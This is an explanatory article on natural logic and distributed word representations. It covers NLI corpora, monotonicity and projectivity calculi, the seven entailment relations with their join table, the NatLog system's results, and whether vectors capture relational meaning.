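# Natural logic and distributed representations: entailment relations as an account of meaning in language models

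## What are natural logic and distributed representations?

Natural logic is a system of inference rules that apply directly to the words, phrases and sentences of an ordinary language such as English, using relations like entailment and exclusion. A distributed representation is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a word, phrase or sentence and spreads the information about it over many coordinates. Logicians and linguists developed natural logic, neural network researchers developed distributed representations, and for a long time the two lines of work had little connection. In 2014 three researchers at Stanford University proposed combining them.

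Bowman, Potts and Manning (2014), in *Learning Distributed Word Representations for Natural Logic Reasoning*, began from the claim that an expression has its meaning, "at least in part", through its inferential connections with other expressions. For example, they describe the word *turtle* mainly by its place in a network of words, rather than by the set of turtles in the world. *Turtle* entails *reptile*, excludes *chair*, and is entailed by *sea turtle*. They argued that vectors are relational too. We can interpret the numbers in the vector for *turtle* only by comparing them with the numbers for other words. They therefore proposed that natural logic is "a natural counterpart" to distributed representations.

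This kind of resemblance doesn't show that vectors can do any logic. The three conceded that vectors were already very good at synonymy but that the results for entailment, contradiction and mutual consistency were mixed. They therefore asked whether we can train vectors to support the reasoning that natural logic describes. Their experiments used two small neural networks and only single words, which left the question open for anything like ordinary text.

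### Entailment, contradiction and the inference task

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Natural logic extends both ideas to words and phrases. *Turtle* entails *reptile* because every turtle is a reptile, and *turtle* excludes *chair* because nothing is both. *Turtle* neither entails nor excludes *pet*, because some turtles are pets and some are not.

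Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging such relations between whole sentences. A person or a program gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: entailment, contradiction, or neutral when neither holds. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it may or may not be true. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

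These sentences come from the instructions given to the crowd workers who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). SNLI has 570,152 English sentence pairs, with photo captions as premises. Captions describe concrete scenes and hardly ever involve time, belief or what ought to happen, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) added MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs covering ten genres of written and spoken English. Both corpora are still in use, for example in *Lost in Inference* (2024), which applies them to large language models.

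The labels in these corpora are looser than the logician's definitions. In the couch example, two dogs could run through a field while some pets sit on a couch somewhere else, so the pair is a contradiction only if the pets are the dogs and both sentences describe the same moment. SNLI's designers discuss a pair in which one sentence has a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other has a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which is a contradiction if both sentences report one event and neutral if they don't. Always assuming a single event doesn't solve the problem, because "I had a sandwich for lunch today" would then contradict any sentence about the appointment of a judge. The designers instead tied each pair to one photograph, which the workers never saw, and asked for alternative captions that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of it. The workers could also use what they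 knew about the world, such as the fact that fields are outdoors.

People usually agree on such labels, but not always. Four more workers judged each of about 57,000 SNLI pairs, giving each pair five labels. At least three of the five matched in 98% of cases, but all five matched in only 58%. Williams and colleagues found almost the same rate of unanimity in MNLI. A program's score on either corpus therefore measures how well it matches majority opinion about what follows from what, which is close to logical validity but not the same.

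### Where natural logic comes from

Logicians have drawn inferences by replacing one term with another since Aristotle. From "all turtles are reptiles" and "all reptiles are animals", an Aristotelian syllogism yields "all turtles are animals", a step that can be read as replacing *reptiles* with the wider term *animals*. Medieval logicians extended the method to sentences of any complexity through their doctrine of distribution, which van Benthem (2007) recounts in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*. They asked whether a sentence makes a statement about all of some class or about none of it, and used the answer to determine which replacements the sentence permits. Leibniz worked in the same tradition.

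Modern logic then took another road, and teachers of logic long used one example to justify it. All horses are animals, so all horse tails are animal tails. The inference, which comes from the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, was supposed to defeat the traditional methods and to need first-order logic, the standard formal language of "for every x" and "there is a y". In that language it looks like this:

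∀x (Hx → Ax) ⊨ ∀x ((Tx ∧ ∃y (Hy ∧ Rxy)) → (Tx ∧ ∃y (Ay ∧ Rxy)))

Here H, A and T stand for being a horse, an animal and a tail, R links a tail to its owner, and ⊨ means "entails". Van Benthem calls the usual story about this example "historically quite false", because traditional logic could handle the inference. *Horse* entails *animal*, so *horse tail* entails *animal tail*, which is the conclusion.

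In 1970 the linguist George Lakoff used the name "natural logic" for a logic that would characterise all the valid inferences people can make in natural language. In the 1980s van Benthem turned the idea into a programme to find the forms of reasoning that can work directly on the surface form of sentences. Work by van Benthem and Víctor Sánchez Valencia produced the monotonicity calculus. *Recent Progress on Monotonicity* (Icard and Moss, 2014) describes the calculus as marking the positions in a sentence where a more general term may replace a more specific one, and those where only a more specific term may replace a more general one. The calculus explains why "Nobody can enter without a valid passport" entails "Nobody can enter without a passport", even though the second sentence drops "valid" from inside two layers of negation.

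However, it cannot represent exclusion. If Stimpy is a cat, then Stimpy is not a poodle, but we cannot reach that conclusion by widening or narrowing terms. In 2009, MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* filled this gap with seven relations that cover exclusion as well as containment. The 2014 proposal uses this version of natural logic.

MacCartney and Manning avoided full translation into first-order logic because it is hard in practice. One of their examples is deciding whether a sentence beginning "Every firm polled saw costs grow more than expected" supports "Every big company in the poll reported cost increases." The first sentence is difficult to write in formal notation, and idioms, ellipsis, vagueness and ambiguity add to the difficulty. They cite a system built on first-order logic that found a proof for fewer than 4% of the problems in an early public test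 of textual inference. The most successful programs of the time skipped logic and measured how similar the two sentences were. Changing *every* to *some* in both sentences leaves them just as similar, but the inference then fails because the firm whose costs grew may have been a small one. Natural logic is their "middle way" between the two approaches. It can account for the effect of *every* without a formal representation of what it means for costs to grow more than expected.

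Natural logic works without translating sentences into a formal language, but it still needs a grammatical analysis. Van Benthem writes that the monotonicity calculus is "definitely not carefree surface analysis", because applying it requires knowing how the parts of a sentence fit together. In "Johan harmed no men and ladies", for example, which words can replace *ladies* and keep the sentence true depends on whether *no* applies to the ladies too.

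Natural logic also needs facts about words that its rules don't supply, such as that *crow* entails *bird*. MacCartney and Manning suggest looking these up in a resource such as WordNet, a hand-built database of English that links each sense of a word to broader terms, called hypernyms, and narrower ones, called hyponyms. For example, its links lead from *dog* through *canid* and *mammal* to *animal*. WordNet comes close to recording entailment between nouns, but it is a poorer guide to exclusion. For their experiments, Bowman and colleagues used words with the same immediate hypernym as a rough substitute for pairs that exclude each other. The substitute is rough because, in their example of *dalmatian*, *pug* and *puppy*, a dalmatian is never a pug but may well be a puppy.

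### How a word becomes a vector

People spent years building WordNet, but word vectors can be learned from plain text without anyone stating facts about meaning. This is possible because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated this idea, called the distributional hypothesis, in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who has never met the word, but reads that ongchoi has leaves, is sautéed with garlic and is served over rice, will correctly guess that it is a leafy green like spinach or chard.

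Counting is the simplest way to put the hypothesis to work. Take each occurrence of a word in a large body of text, look at the four words on either side, and keep a tally of which words turn up there. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia for three words (the rows) and three of their possible neighbours (the columns):

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
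| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. To compare two of them, the usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Without dividing by length, common words would look similar to everything because they have larger counts everywhere. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, though raw counts never give a negative value. It is 0.996 for *digital* and *information* and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

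Real count vectors have a coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 of them, and nearly all are zero. Learned vectors are much shorter, usually between 50 and 1,000 coordinates, and they work better, though no single coordinate has a clear meaning. An embedding is the learned vector assigned to a particular expression. The program word2vec learns embeddings by guessing which words appear near each other. It starts with a random vector for every word and then moves through a text. When it reaches "apricot jam", it adjusts the vectors for *apricot* and *jam* to raise their dot product. It also picks a few words at random, such as *Tolstoy* and *matrix*, and adjusts their vectors to lower their dot products with *apricot*. After many millions of these steps, words that appear in similar contexts have vectors that are close together.

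*Distributional* describes the source of a representation's information, the contexts in which words occur, while *distributed* describes its form, a vector with the information spread across its coordinates. Bowman (2016), in *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*, points out that the two often go together but need not. The 2014 proposal concerns distributed representations in general, whether or not they are distributional. For example, a network can learn a vector for *turtle* from a list of logical relations, without any sentences that contain the word.

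Sentences are harder to represent as vectors than words. Most sentences that people write have never occurred before, so there are no contexts to count. A network has to learn from examples how to compute a sentence's vector from the vectors of its parts.

### One vector per word, or one per context

Word2vec and GloVe both produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. GloVe, which Manning and two colleagues published in 2014, fits its vectors to a single table of co-occurrence counts for an entire collection of text. Bowman, Potts and Manning used GloVe vectors as one of the starting points for their networks. Static vectors take little compute to produce and are fairly easy to study, and people still use them. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) describes a set retrained in 2024, partly because the original has no vector for *covid*.

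The drawback is that *mouse* gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device. This is a problem for natural logic, because only the animal sense entails *rodent*. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, produces contextual vectors instead. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed starting vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector using the vectors around it. By the upper layers, the vector for *mouse* in "the cat chased the mouse" differs from the one in "she plugged in the mouse". In most current language models, only earlier tokens can influence later ones, so the words that show which sense is meant have to come before *mouse*. It is therefore less clear what "the vector for *turtle*" refers to, since the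 word has a separate vector at each layer in every sentence where it appears.

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a text. Pretraining is the long first stage of its training, in which it only predicts the next token across a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained network on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as SNLI pairs with their labels or questions with good answers.

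Fine-tuning on SNLI trains a network on explicit judgments about entailment. Pretraining does not, but its text contains many hints about entailment. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, give the sentence "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by flowers." A network that learns to expect *flowers* at the end has picked up some evidence that roses are a kind of flower. But nobody labelled that relation as entailment, and the network would have been trained in the same way if the sentence had ended in *bees*.

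## How does natural logic work out entailment from relations between words?

Natural logic compares two sentences by turning one into the other through small edits, such as replacing *cat* with *dog* or inserting *not*. It starts with the relation between words in each edit, works out how the rest of the sentence affects that relation, and then combines the results of the edits. The monotonicity calculus does this for containment, and MacCartney and Manning's model also covers exclusion.

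### Contexts that preserve or reverse entailment

*Parrot* entails *bird*, and "some parrots talk" entails "some birds talk". *No* reverses the direction of entailment. *Carp* entails *fish*, but "no fish talk" entails "no carp talk".

Logicians describe the difference by treating *some* and *no* as functions, which take the meaning of a word or phrase and return the meaning of a longer one. Write a ≤ b when a entails b, which for nouns means that every a is a b. Then:

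f is upward monotone if a ≤ b always implies f(a) ≤ f(b)

f is downward monotone, or antitone, if a ≤ b always implies f(b) ≤ f(a)

Some functions neither preserve nor reverse entailment. *Most* does neither for the step from *human* to *animal*, because "most humans talk" and "most animals talk" can each be true without the other.

A quantifier such as *every* has two arguments, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and it may treat them differently. "Every aardvark sees a hyena" entails "every brave aardvark sees a hyena", with a more specific noun phrase, and also "every aardvark sees a carnivore", with a more general verb phrase. Icard and Moss list the behaviour of the common quantifiers:

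| Quantifier | Noun phrase | Verb phrase |
|---|---|---|
| every | downward | upward |
| some | upward | upward |
| no | downward | downward |
| not every | upward | downward |
| most | neither | upward |
| exactly five | neither | neither |

When one function is nested inside another, reversals cancel in pairs, much as minus signs do in arithmetic. In −(7 + 2⁻ˣ), for example, x is under two minus signs. Raising x lowers −x, which lowers 2⁻ˣ, and the outer minus sign reverses this, so the whole expression rises. We therefore know it is larger for x = 4 than for x = 3 without calculating either value.

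The polarity of a position in a sentence is the combined effect of all the functions around it. In 1986, van Benthem proposed an algorithm for finding it, which Sánchez Valencia worked out in detail. The algorithm marks the whole sentence + and moves through its grammatical structure towards the individual words. It keeps the current mark when it enters the argument of an upward function and flips the mark when it enters the argument of a downward function. Inside the argument of a function that is neither, no replacement is safe. Otherwise, a more general word can replace a word marked +, and a more specific word can replace one marked −.

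MacCartney and Manning's example is "Nobody can enter without pants", which has this structure:

(nobody (can ((without pants) enter)))

The sentence *Nobody can enter without pants* starts at +. *Nobody* is downward, so everything in its argument gets −. *Can* is upward and changes nothing. *Without* is downward and flips the mark on *pants* back to +, so we can replace *pants* with the more general word *clothes*. The original sentence therefore entails *Nobody can enter without clothes*.

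We can check this by working outwards from the word *pants*. *Pants* entails *clothes*. *Without* reverses the direction, so "without clothes" entails "without pants", and "can enter without clothes" entails "can enter without pants". *Nobody* reverses it again, so "nobody can enter without pants" entails "nobody can enter without clothes".

Grammar also seems to follow polarity. English speakers accept "no one found any evidence" but not "everyone found any evidence". Words like *any*, *ever* and *yet*, which linguists call negative polarity items, appear mostly in downward positions. The match isn't perfect, because "do you have any evidence?" is fine even though a question is not downward monotone in any obvious way.

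The match between downward expressions and the contexts where negative polarity items occur is imperfect but close enough to be useful. Icard and Moss describe a 2009 program by Danescu, Lee and Ducott that searched a large body of text for expressions that occur with negative polarity items more often than their overall frequency would predict. The program identified downward expressions with 80% precision, and many of those it found were not on any earlier list. Unlabelled text therefore contains evidence about which contexts reverse entailment.

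### Seven ways for two sets to be related

To arrive at their seven relations, MacCartney and Manning treated words as sets. *Cat* stands for the set of cats and *dog* for the set of dogs, both inside a universe U of everything under discussion. Write x′ for everything in U that is outside x. Two sets x and y then divide the universe into four regions:

x ∩ y, x ∩ y′, x′ ∩ y, x′ ∩ y′

Each region is either empty or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and every pair of sets fits exactly one of them.

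If no region is empty, x and y are independent. If exactly one region is empty, the relation is forward entailment (x ∩ y′ is empty), reverse entailment (x′ ∩ y), alternation (x ∩ y) or cover (x′ ∩ y′). Six patterns have two empty regions. In one, x ∩ y′ and x′ ∩ y are empty, so the sets are equal. In another, x ∩ y and x′ ∩ y′ are empty, so each set is the complement of the other.

In the four remaining patterns with two empty regions, and in all five patterns with three or four, at least one of the sets is empty or contains everything. MacCartney and Manning call these nine patterns degenerate. They leave them out because people rarely use an expression that is true of nothing, such as *round square cupola*, or one that is true of everything, such as *exists*. That leaves seven relations, all between sets that are neither empty nor universal:

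| Relation of x to y | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | x = y | couch, sofa |
| forward entailment | x ⊂ y | crow, bird |
| reverse entailment | x ⊃ y | European, French |
| negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | human, nonhuman |
| alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | cat, dog |
| cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | animal, nonhuman |
| independence | all other cases | hungry, hippo |

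The same definitions work for sentences if we treat a sentence as the set of possible situations in which it is true. For example, "Stimpy is a cat" and "Stimpy is a dog" are related by alternation, because no situation makes both true and some make neither true. Under the three NLI labels, equivalence and forward entailment count as entailment, negation and alternation as contradiction, and the other three relations as neutral.

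Independence is the default relation. In his doctoral thesis, *Natural Language Inference*, MacCartney (2009) counted the pairs of sets that fall under each relation. By his formula, 78% of the pairs of sets in a universe of ten objects are independent, and the share approaches 100% as the universe grows.

Cover is rare in practice, and MacCartney often had to construct examples by pairing a general term with the negation of a more specific one, as with *animal* and *nonhuman*. The theory needs cover because *not* turns alternation into cover. In his example, nothing is both French and German, so everything is either not French or not German, and many things are neither French nor German.

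Assigning a relation to a pair of words takes some judgment. Most antonyms are related by alternation rather than negation, since something can be neither hot nor cold. Unrelated nouns, such as *battle* and *chalk*, usually exclude each other, while unrelated adjectives, such as *weak* and *temporary*, are usually independent. The relation between two verbs can depend on knowledge of the world, since a person who is skiing is surely not asleep but may well be talking.

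Entailment relations are also hard to assign to place names. "In Kyoto" entails "in Japan", but if *Kyoto* entailed *Japan*, then "Kyoto is a beautiful city" would entail "Japan is a beautiful city".

Insertions and deletions also produce relations. Deleting a modifier normally gives forward entailment, as in the step from *red car* to *car*, and inserting one gives reverse entailment. Some modifiers are exceptions. Deleting *former* from *former student* gives alternation because a former student is not a student, and deleting *alleged* from *alleged spy* gives independence because an alleged spy may or may not be a spy. Inserting or deleting *not* gives negation.

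Verbs such as *manage* and *refuse* have their own entries. For this purpose, "he managed to escape" is equivalent to "he escaped", and "he refused to fight" alternates with "he fought". MacCartney and Manning adapted this part of the model from earlier work by Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen.

### Joining one relation to the next

A sequence of edits produces a chain of relations, and the join combines them. If R holds between x and y, and S holds between y and z, then the join of R and S is the relation that follows between x and z:

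R ⋈ S = {⟨x, z⟩ : there is a y such that ⟨x, y⟩ ∈ R and ⟨y, z⟩ ∈ S}

Forward entailment joined with itself gives forward entailment, as in the chain from *crow* to *bird* to *animal*. Negation joined with itself gives equivalence. Alternation joined with negation gives forward entailment, which follows from the definitions. If x alternates with y, and y is the negation of z, then x entails z.

1. Since y ∩ z = ∅ and y ∪ z = U, z is exactly y′.
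2. Since x ∩ y = ∅, everything in x is in y′, so x ⊆ z.
3. If x were equal to z, then x ∪ y would equal U, which the definition of alternation rules out. So x ⊂ z.

For example, *fish* alternates with *human*, and *human* is the negation of *nonhuman*, so *fish* entails *nonhuman*. Conversely, whenever x ⊂ z, we can choose y = z′, and then x alternates with y and y is the negation of z. The join of alternation and negation is therefore exactly forward entailment.

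Joining alternation with alternation does not determine a single relation. If x and z both exclude y, x and z can still be related in several ways. In MacCartney's examples, *gasoline* and *petrol* both exclude *water*, and they are equivalent. *Pistol* and *gun* both exclude *knife*, and *pistol* entails *gun*. *Dog* and *terrier* both exclude *cat*, and here the entailment is reversed, with *terrier* entailing *dog*. *Rose* and *daisy* both exclude *orchid*, and they also exclude each other.

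The two words can also be independent, as *woman* and *doctor* are, though both exclude *frog*. We can rule out only negation and cover, because x and z both exclude everything in y and so cannot together exhaust the universe.

MacCartney computed all the joins by extending the method of regions to three sets, which divide the universe into eight regions and so give 256 patterns. The table below shows the joins for five of the relations, with a dash where more than one relation is possible. The rows give the relation of x to y, and the columns that of y to z.

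| | forward | reverse | negation | alternation | cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | forward | – | alternation | alternation | – |
| reverse | – | reverse | cover | – | cover |
| negation | cover | alternation | equivalence | reverse | forward |
| alternation | – | alternation | forward | – | forward |
| cover | cover | – | reverse | reverse | – |

Joining any relation with equivalence leaves it unchanged. Joining independence with negation gives independence, but joining it with any other relation except equivalence gives no definite result. Of the 49 joins, 32 give a single relation.

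Later joins rarely recover information lost in an earlier one, so the method works best on short chains. When MacCartney and Manning joined relations picked at random, all seven relations became possible after an average of five joins. Real edit sequences are not random, and many never use an indeterminate join.

### How a sentence changes each relation

Monotonicity describes what a context does to forward and reverse entailment. Projectivity extends this to all seven relations. Each function has a projectivity signature, which lists the relation it produces from each of the seven. There are 7⁷ = 823,543 possible signatures, but MacCartney and Manning expect natural languages to use at most a handful.

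These are the signatures of four important words. Equivalence and independence pass through all of them unchanged.

| Relation between the parts | *not* | *some*, either argument | *no*, either argument | *every*, noun phrase | *every*, verb phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward | reverse | forward | reverse | reverse | forward |
| reverse | forward | reverse | forward | forward | reverse |
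| negation | negation | cover | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| alternation | cover | independence | independence | independence | alternation |
| cover | alternation | cover | alternation | alternation | independence |

*Early* and *late* alternate, but "someone was early" and "someone was late" are independent, because different people may have arrived at different times. "Everyone was early" and "everyone was late" still alternate, because they cannot both be true. The column for *no* follows from the columns for *some* and *not*, since "no fish talk" is the negation of "some fish talk". For example, *some* turns negation into cover and *not* turns cover into alternation, so *no* turns negation into alternation.

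Several entries depend on the assumption that no expression is vacuous. If nobody came, a logician would usually count "everyone was early" and "everyone was late" as both true, so the two sentences would no longer be in alternation. MacCartney and Manning make the assumption anyway because people seldom say "everyone" when there is nobody it could refer to.

MacCartney also departs from standard propositional logic in his treatment of *if*. He takes "if it's sunny, we surf" and "if it's sunny, we ski" to exclude each other, whereas in standard logic both would be true on any day without sun. He argues that the standard conditional is a poor model of how people use *if*, so he bases the word's signature on a judgment about English.

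### From "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle"

The full method first finds a sequence of edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis. For each edit, it takes the relation between the words and projects it through the surrounding sentence. It then joins the resulting relations in order.

| Sentence after the edit | Edit | Relation between the words | Relation to the previous sentence | Relation of the premise to this sentence |
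|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimpy is a dog | replace *cat* with *dog* | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| Stimpy is not a dog | insert *not* | negation | negation | forward entailment |
| Stimpy is not a poodle | replace *dog* with *poodle* | reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment |

The first edit produces a sentence that contradicts the premise, but this isn't a problem because the method tracks the relation between the sentences, not whether they are true. The second edit joins alternation with negation, as in the proof above, which gives forward entailment. In the third, *dog* is more general than *poodle*, so the relation between the words is reverse entailment. *Not* turns this into forward entailment, and joining it with the forward entailment from the second edit gives forward entailment again. So "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle".

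The same method can find contradictions. For example, suppose the premise is "We were not permitted to smoke" and the hypothesis is "We smoked Cuban cigars". Deleting *permitted to* gives reverse entailment, because a person may have permission to smoke and not do it. *Not* turns this into forward entailment. Deleting *not* gives negation, and forward entailment joined with negation gives alternation. Adding *Cuban cigars* makes the sentence more specific, which is reverse entailment. Alternation joined with reverse entailment is still alternation, so the premise and hypothesis exclude each other.

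### Where the edit method fails

The theory doesn't include a method for finding the edits, and their order can affect the result. But when MacCartney tried all six orders of the three edits that lead from "The doctor didn't hesitate to recommend Prozac" to "The doctor recommended medication", every order gave forward entailment.

He had less success with "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans" and "James Dean didn't dance without pants". Two of the edit sequences he tried showed that the first sentence entails the second. A third inserted *not* inside the phrase governed by *refuse*, so that Dean refused not to move. This sequence required joining alternation with alternation, and the next edit removed all remaining information. The result wasn't wrong, but it was useless because it allowed all seven relations, including forward entailment.

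The method is also limited to comparing one premise with one hypothesis, and has no general way to combine premises. It therefore cannot perform some basic steps in logic, such as concluding B from "A or B" and "not A". We can partly work around this by recording a premise such as "all men are mortal" as a relation between the words *men* and *mortal*. "Socrates is a man" then entails "Socrates is mortal" by a single substitution.

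Even with one premise, the method misses some simple equivalences. "Not all birds fly" means the same as "some birds do not fly", by one of de Morgan's laws for quantifiers. Three edits turn the first sentence into the second. Deleting *not* gives negation. Replacing *all* with *some* gives forward entailment, and negation joined with forward entailment gives cover. Inserting *not* before the verb gives negation, which *some* turns into cover. Cover joined with cover could be any of five relations, including equivalence, so the method cannot establish that the sentences are equivalent. MacCartney found the same result for all six orders of the edits.

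Presuppositions cause errors in natural logic. "He admitted that he knew" entails "he knew", so deleting *admitted that* seems to give forward entailment. *Not* should reverse this, so that "he didn't know" entails "he didn't admit that he knew". But the second sentence presupposes that he did know, so the two cannot comfortably be true together. Negation leaves a presupposition in place, and the projectivity signature for *not* has no entry for that. MacCartney kept the faulty rule in his program because it gave the right answer more often than not.

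MacCartney and Manning had no proof that the method is sound, that is, that it never derives a relation that doesn't hold. They thought that different edit orders could give incompatible answers if a language had words with sufficiently odd properties, but they knew of no such words in any natural language.

### What logicians have since proved

Formal work on these calculi examines whether they are sound and complete. A calculus is sound if everything it derives from a set of assumptions is true in every model of those assumptions, and complete if it derives everything that is true in every such model.

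Icard and Moss stated the monotonicity calculus in five rules. Every term is ≤ itself, and if t ≤ u and u ≤ v, then t ≤ v. Two more rules allow replacement in upward and downward positions. The last rule is that if one function is ≤ another, its value for any argument is ≤ the other's value for that argument. For instance, these rules derive "every animal runs" ≤ "most cat runs", in the paper's simplified grammar, from *cat* ≤ *animal* and *every* ≤ *most*.

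The calculus was proved sound before it was proved complete. In *A Complete Calculus of Monotone and Antitone Higher-Order Functions*, Icard and Moss proved completeness assuming that any two elements of a basic domain have an upper and a lower bound. In *A Completeness Result for Inequational Reasoning in a Full Higher-Order Setting*, Moss and Icard (2022) proved it for terms without variables over the full range of functions, where words can be marked as upward monotone, downward monotone or both.

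Completeness here means that the rules derive everything that follows from the monotonicity marks and the listed assumptions, whatever else the words mean. Many valid English inferences depend on more than that. The 2014 survey by Icard and Moss gives the example of inferring "someone does not cry" from "not everyone cries", which monotonicity alone does not justify. Another example is inferring "everyone who likes every clarinetist likes Pat" from "Pat is a clarinetist".

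Icard (2012), in *Inclusion and Exclusion in Natural Language*, did the same kind of work for exclusion. His projectivity calculus explains the signatures through how functions treat *and* and *or*. For example, a function is multiplicative if f(x and y) is the same as f(x) and f(y). *Every* is multiplicative in its verb phrase, because everyone is tired and hungry exactly when everyone is tired and everyone is hungry.

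*Every* preserves alternation in its second argument. If nothing can be both early and late, then "everyone was early" and "everyone was late" together mean "everyone was both early and late", which is false if there is at least one person.

*Some* is additive, meaning that it distributes over *or*. "Some people are tired or hungry" is equivalent to "some people are tired or some people are hungry." "At least two" is upward monotone in the same places as *some*, but it is not additive. If one person is tired and another is hungry, then at least two people are tired or hungry, even if there aren't two who are tired or two who are hungry. The monotonicity calculus therefore doesn't distinguish the two quantifiers, but they need different signatures for exclusion.

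Some negative polarity items are also sensitive to these finer classes. English speakers accept "no scholar has written about it in years" but not "few scholars have written about it in years", although both *no* and *few* are downward in that position. "No scholar writes or teaches" is equivalent to "no scholar writes and no scholar teaches". The same equivalence fails for *few*, because few scholars may write and few may teach while more than a few do one or the other.

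In the main example, Icard starts from "Every job that involves a giant squid is dangerous" and derives "Not every job that involves a cephalopod is safe".

1. *Dangerous* and *safe* alternate, and *every* preserves this in its verb phrase, so replacing one with the other gives alternation.
2. *Giant squid* entails *cephalopod*, but it lies in the downward argument of *every*, so this replacement gives reverse entailment. Alternation joined with reverse entailment is alternation.
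3. Replacing *every* with *not every* gives negation, and alternation joined with negation is forward entailment.

Icard proved that his calculus is sound, a guarantee the original method lacked. He also changed the relations slightly, so that they can overlap and independence holds between any two expressions. Deriving independence therefore conveys no information, but it is always true. This matters for soundness because MacCartney and Manning's program replaces every indeterminate join with independence, which could be false under their original definition, since the two expressions may be equivalent.

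Icard's calculus is incomplete and still cannot derive de Morgan's laws in general. Its result can also still depend on which intermediate steps we choose. Going directly from "some squid" to "some cephalopod" gives forward entailment. If we go through "some octopus" instead, the first step gives independence, and no later step can recover the entailment. *A Revised Projectivity Calculus for Inclusion and Exclusion Reasoning* (2020) identifies further inadequacies in the calculus and extends the range of inferences by basing the signatures on different properties of functions.

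In *Synthetic logic*, Djalali (2014) treated the join table as a generalised form of the Aristotelian syllogism, where each entry is a rule of inference. One rule, for instance, derives "x entails z" from "x alternates with y" and "y is the negation of z". He left out independence and the joins with no definite result, because his language has no *or* to express several possibilities. He then added rules for complements, for reversing a relation and for detecting contradictory assumptions, and proved the system sound and complete.

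As Djalali points out, this can serve as the logic of a network of words such as WordNet. Given some relations between words, it determines which others follow. It doesn't cover what happens to those relations inside a sentence, so the completeness proof doesn't solve the problems with projection.

### NatLog and its scores

MacCartney and Manning (2008), in *Modeling Semantic Containment and Exclusion in Natural Language Inference*, turned the model into a program called NatLog, which took its edits from other sources. A machine-learned classifier used WordNet and other resources to predict the relation between the words in each edit. NatLog used handwritten patterns to find words such as *no* and *without* in the grammatical structure and identify which parts of the sentence they affected.

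The researchers tested NatLog on FraCaS, a 1996 set of 346 inference problems in nine sections, each covering one kind of linguistic construction. They excluded the problems with several premises, about 44% of the total. NatLog gave the correct label, out of the three, for 70% of the remaining problems. When it labeled a problem an entailment, it was right 89% of the time.

NatLog's results varied widely by subject. It got all but one of the problems right in the section on quantifiers, which is the largest and the best suited to natural logic. It averaged 87% across the five sections closest to what the theory covers. Its results in the other four were mediocre, as expected, because those sections concern constructions the theory leaves out, such as ellipsis.

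NatLog did much worse on RTE3, a public test from 2007 with longer and more natural premises. Its accuracy was 59% on a choice between two labels, where guessing would get about 50%. Many of the problems depended on paraphrase, reasoning about time or extracting facts from a long passage, none of which NatLog could handle.

NatLog still had fairly high precision, so the researchers added it to an existing Stanford system that compared the two texts statistically. This raised accuracy by 4%. Later hybrid systems replaced some of NatLog's own parts with neural networks.

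## In what sense is meaning relational, and do vectors share that sense?

Natural logic and word vectors are both relational, but the relations differ. Philosophers disagree about whether relations between words are enough for meaning.

### Two readings of "at least in part"

Bowman and colleagues wrote that inferential connections give expressions their meanings "at least in part". On a strong reading, these connections constitute meaning, so *turtle* means what it does because it entails *reptile*, excludes *chair*, and so on. On a weak reading, the connections are only the part of meaning needed for inference. *Turtle* may get its meaning from something else, such as a link between the word and actual turtles, and its entailments follow from that meaning.

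The words "in part" don't settle which reading is right, since someone could hold that inferential connections constitute only some of a word's meaning. The 2014 experiments didn't depend on the answer, because they only tested whether networks could learn the relations. Natural logic doesn't depend on it either. MacCartney and Manning left the relations between words to lexical semantics, the study of word meaning, and their program can use them without a theory of why they hold.

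Natural logic therefore needs only the weak reading. The strong reading is a philosophical theory, which its supporters call inferential role semantics, conceptual role semantics or inferentialism. On either reading, a network that learns every entailment correctly has what it needs for inference. Only the strong reading implies that it also has at least some of what the words mean.

### Similarity and entailment are different relations

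Cosine similarity is a matter of degree. It is also symmetric, because v · w = w · v, so *turtle* is exactly as similar to *reptile* as *reptile* is to *turtle*. Entailment has no degrees in natural logic, where any two expressions stand in exactly one of the seven relations. Two of the seven, forward and reverse entailment, have a direction, since every turtle is a reptile but not every reptile is a turtle.

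The symmetry comes from cosine similarity, not from the vectors themselves. A network that takes two vectors as ordered inputs can give a different answer when *turtle* and *reptile* are swapped, as the networks of 2014 did.

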